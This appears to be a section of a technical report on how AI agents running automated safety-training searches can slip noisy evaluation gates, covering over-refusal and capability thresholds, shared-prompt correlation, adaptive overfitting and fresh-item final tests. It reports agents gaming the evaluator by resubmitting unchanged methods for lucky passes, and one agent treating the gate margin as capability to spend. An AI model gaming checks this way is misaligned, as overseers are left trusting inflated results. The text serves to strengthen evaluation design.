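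The example assumes that a model can become safer by becoming less capable. If safety and capability were unrelated, the winner would be no less capable than the average passing model. Chen and colleagues found a clear tradeoff of this kind for one sort of helpfulness. In a side experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each tried to raise the score on a single safety benchmark, and an extra gate rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80% and 95% of the safety gap, while the accepted ones closed 29% and 43%.

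There is less evidence of a trade between safety and instruction following. One agent working on sycophancy added a note to the team's shared literature survey recommending a technique as an easy way to "buy back capability margin", which suggests that it treated the distance to the gate as capability it could give up. Five of the ten small-model winners also had IFEval falls close to the gate's limit. Selection that favors candidates near the limit would produce that pattern, but so would training methods that tend to lower IFEval by about 10 points. Plotting the IFEval change against the safety score for all the candidates in a run would help to distinguish these explanations.

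### The 32B and 72B runs

In two larger runs in the same study, the winning submissions came close to the limit of a gate, though that gate measured over-refusal (refusing requests the model should have answered) rather than capability. Twelve agents worked for a week on the open model GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The auditing tool Petri ran 548 adversarial conversations with each submitted model, and the safety score combined how much of each of the ten safety gaps the method had closed.

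A judge model also rated each conversation for over-refusal, from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request). The gate again used the non-overlap rule, rejecting a submission only if its whole interval lay above the upper end of the untrained model's 95% interval.

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejections that involved over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
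| Untrained model's over-refusal | 1.011 | 1.002 |
| Over-refusal line | 1.024 | 1.005 |
| Winner's over-refusal (95% interval) | 1.047 (1.024 to 1.071) | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.030) |
| Winner's safety score | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Highest rejected safety score | 48.02 | 54.42 |

The lower end of the 32B winner's interval equaled the threshold to three decimal places. The 72B winner cleared its threshold by 0.001, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this verdict "carries real measurement noise". The over-refusal gate also determined which submissions won. In the 32B run, it rejected every submission that scored between the winner and the top score of 48.02. In the 72B run, it rejected all 12 submissions that outscored the winner, although some also failed on GSM8K.

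An ordinary significance test would probably have rejected both winners. If the trained and untrained results are treated as separate samples, the published intervals imply one-sided p-values of roughly 0.004 for the 32B winner and 0.03 for the 72B winner. These values are approximate because the ratings, a few high ones among hundreds of 1s, are not normally distributed.

The gate still kept the search from choosing the 32B submission that scored 48.02. That model beat the winner on nine of the ten behaviours, but its over-refusal rating was 1.871, far above the gate's limit. The winner's rating rose much less, to 1.047, which is about the average a model would get if three of the 548 conversations received the worst rating and all the others the best.

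However, the judge rated conversations designed to provoke harmful behaviour, which give a model few chances to refuse harmless requests. The effect on ordinary users could be larger, and a separate set of harmless requests would measure it better.

### When candidates share the same prompts

The 99.9% figure in the first example assumes that chance errors in the candidates' scores are independent. In practice, all the candidates answer the same prompts, and the gate compares them with the same starting score. If those prompts include few of the instructions that this kind of training makes models worse at following, every candidate looks better than it is.

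When the candidates' measured losses are correlated, 20 candidates amount to fewer than 20 independent chances to pass. If the correlation is 0.5, the probability that at least one candidate with a 15-point loss passes is about 82%. If the correlation is 1, the probability is 28%, the same as for one candidate.

But shared luck can let a group of damaged candidates through together. Suppose the starting model's true accuracy is 70% but it scores 68%. The trained models then pass if they score above about 55%, and more than half of those whose true accuracy fell by 15 points get through. Testing more candidates will not reveal the mistake, because they are all compared with the same low score.

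### What a search can learn from scores

Reusing the same items causes a further problem if earlier results influence which candidate is tried next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this in machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

For example, someone could submit many sets of random answers to a leaderboard of yes-or-no questions. About half of the sets will score above 50% by chance. A majority vote among those sets will score higher still, because each one agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than not. The leaderboard then shows a method that beats chance, but the method gets only half of new questions right. This can happen without anyone seeing a test answer, because the scores alone provide enough information.

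The size of the problem depends on whether the candidates were fixed in advance. If they were, a standard worst-case bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the candidates at once) says that with 95% probability, every score on n items is within

√(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n))

of the truth, where k is the number of candidates. On 200 items, this is 9.6 points for one candidate and 14.7 points for 150. If each candidate may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √k, which is much faster.

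Hiding the test examples from an agent helps prevent overfitting, but Blum and Hardt's result shows that it is not enough in principle. Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent never sees the examples "so it cannot overfit a benchmark" is therefore too strong. The risk of overfitting is smaller for the capability gate than for the safety benchmarks, because the evaluator gave the agents only a pass or a fail for capability.

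In practice, overfitting of this kind is often mild. Blum and Hardt found little of it in a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) trained 36,000 models and found statistically significant overfitting in all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark. But in many runs, tuning on the test set picked the same settings as tuning on separate data. The paper concludes that the practical risk is much smaller than worst-case theory predicts.

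AI agents can behave the same way. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents search for better models on eight datasets, reusing each dataset's validation set throughout. Scores on the validation set and on hidden data stayed close over as many as several hundred attempts.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) found the opposite. A coding agent looked for ways to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Across 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models used for feedback fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but this improvement was all overfitting, since the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

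The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The agent in *cua-speedrun* had only six models to learn from, while Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 items. For 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, they calculate a worst-case error of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 items, the same formula gives 12 and 23 points. These limits are not predictions, but a developer can't assume that reassuring results from large validation sets apply to a gate with 200 prompts.

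### One final test on fresh items

The most reliable remedy is to use the quick gate only for screening, then test the selected candidate once on items not used in the search. Bad luck or overfitting during screening can't affect this final test, so its error rate is the one the designer chose.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) builds this separation into its definition of automated research. The agent may use one evaluator freely during the search but may not use the other to guide its choices. *AIRA_2* (2026) says that one cause of overfitting is using the same validation set for search and final selection. It cites earlier experiments on machine learning competitions in which choosing the final submission by test score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Real competitors could not choose this way, but better candidates were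 already available and the validation score had failed to select them.

The alternative is to make every candidate pass a test strict enough to allow for the number of attempts. With 150 candidates and a total error rate of 5%, each test can have at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of wrongly passing a model. At a 2-point margin and 20% churn, each test then needs about 9,000 prompts instead of about 3,090, and the whole search takes about 1.35 million responses. Screening 150 candidates on 200 prompts each and then testing only the winner on 3,090 prompts takes about 33,000 responses.

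The main burden is obtaining fresh items, since IFEval is too small to supply them. The items also stop being fresh once somebody uses the result to choose another candidate. A developer who wants a reserve in case the winner fails can name three finalists in advance and divide the 5% error rate among them, which takes about 43% more prompts per test.

Chen and colleagues tested safety in two stages, using the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods and Petri only for the final test. They warn that the winning safety scores are too high because each is the best of about 150 noisy results. The same bias affects the capability results, since the models had to pass a noisy gate to be selected.

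### Keeping the search away from the edge

A final test can only reject a bad winner. In the invented example it would usually do so, and the whole search would have produced a model that the developer cannot release. The search is therefore worth changing as well.

**The evaluator can make capability part of the score** by subtracting a penalty from a method's safety score for each point of capability lost, instead of only passing or failing the method. In the example, each point of capability lost comes with a gain of two points of safety, so the undamaged candidates win if the penalty is three, but a candidate with the 15-point loss still wins if it is one. The developer has to choose the penalty, and with 200 prompts, noise in the capability score will also affect the ranking.

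A simpler rule is to choose the method with the smallest capability loss among those with similar safety scores. This may sacrifice little safety. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of two leaderboards, scoring them on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than one near the middle (5.7 and 5.4). For prompt injection, the top-ranked method scored 2.1 and the middle one 2.5. They audited only four methods in each run and treat the pattern as an open question.

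In most of the 39 cheating cases among Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. A method that passes 28% of the time has an 81% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Limiting attempts reduces this risk but also prevents honest repeats. Averaging all the results for a method is better, because repeats then make the estimate more accurate. Someone still has to decide when two slightly different methods count as the same one.

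The evaluator can also reveal less about the scores. Blum and Hardt's proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best. This assumes that a researcher only cares whether a model has improved on the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. Bertran and colleagues went further and told their agents only whether each model was an improvement. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. But an agent that sees only "pass" cannot tell how close its model is to failing, so a penalty for lost capability needs its own set of items, separate from those that decide the final verdict.

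**Retraining the winner with new seeds** can help show whether its result came from a lucky training run. Three new runs of each of the ten small-model winners would take about 15 GPU-hours, plus testing, which is little compared with the search. A 72-billion-parameter model would need far more GPU time. The new runs test the method rather than the original checkpoint, which still needs the fresh-item test before release.

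Bertran and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which a new agent rebuilt the model from a short description without access to the validation set. When they deliberately encouraged overfitting, this check caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

**Testing on benchmarks kept out of the search can reveal narrow gains.** Fresh IFEval prompts can reveal that a score was due to luck, but not that a method only improves performance on IFEval's types of instruction. In the jailbreak experiment, the typical agent's best method closed 24% to 79% of the gap on the benchmark its team was trying to improve. But when Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three other refusal benchmarks, its average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

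For capability, a developer could screen candidates with IFEval and keep IFBench, or a private set of instructions, for the final test. A different benchmark needs its own margin. A private set also takes work to write and check, and outsiders cannot verify the result unless the developer later publishes the items.
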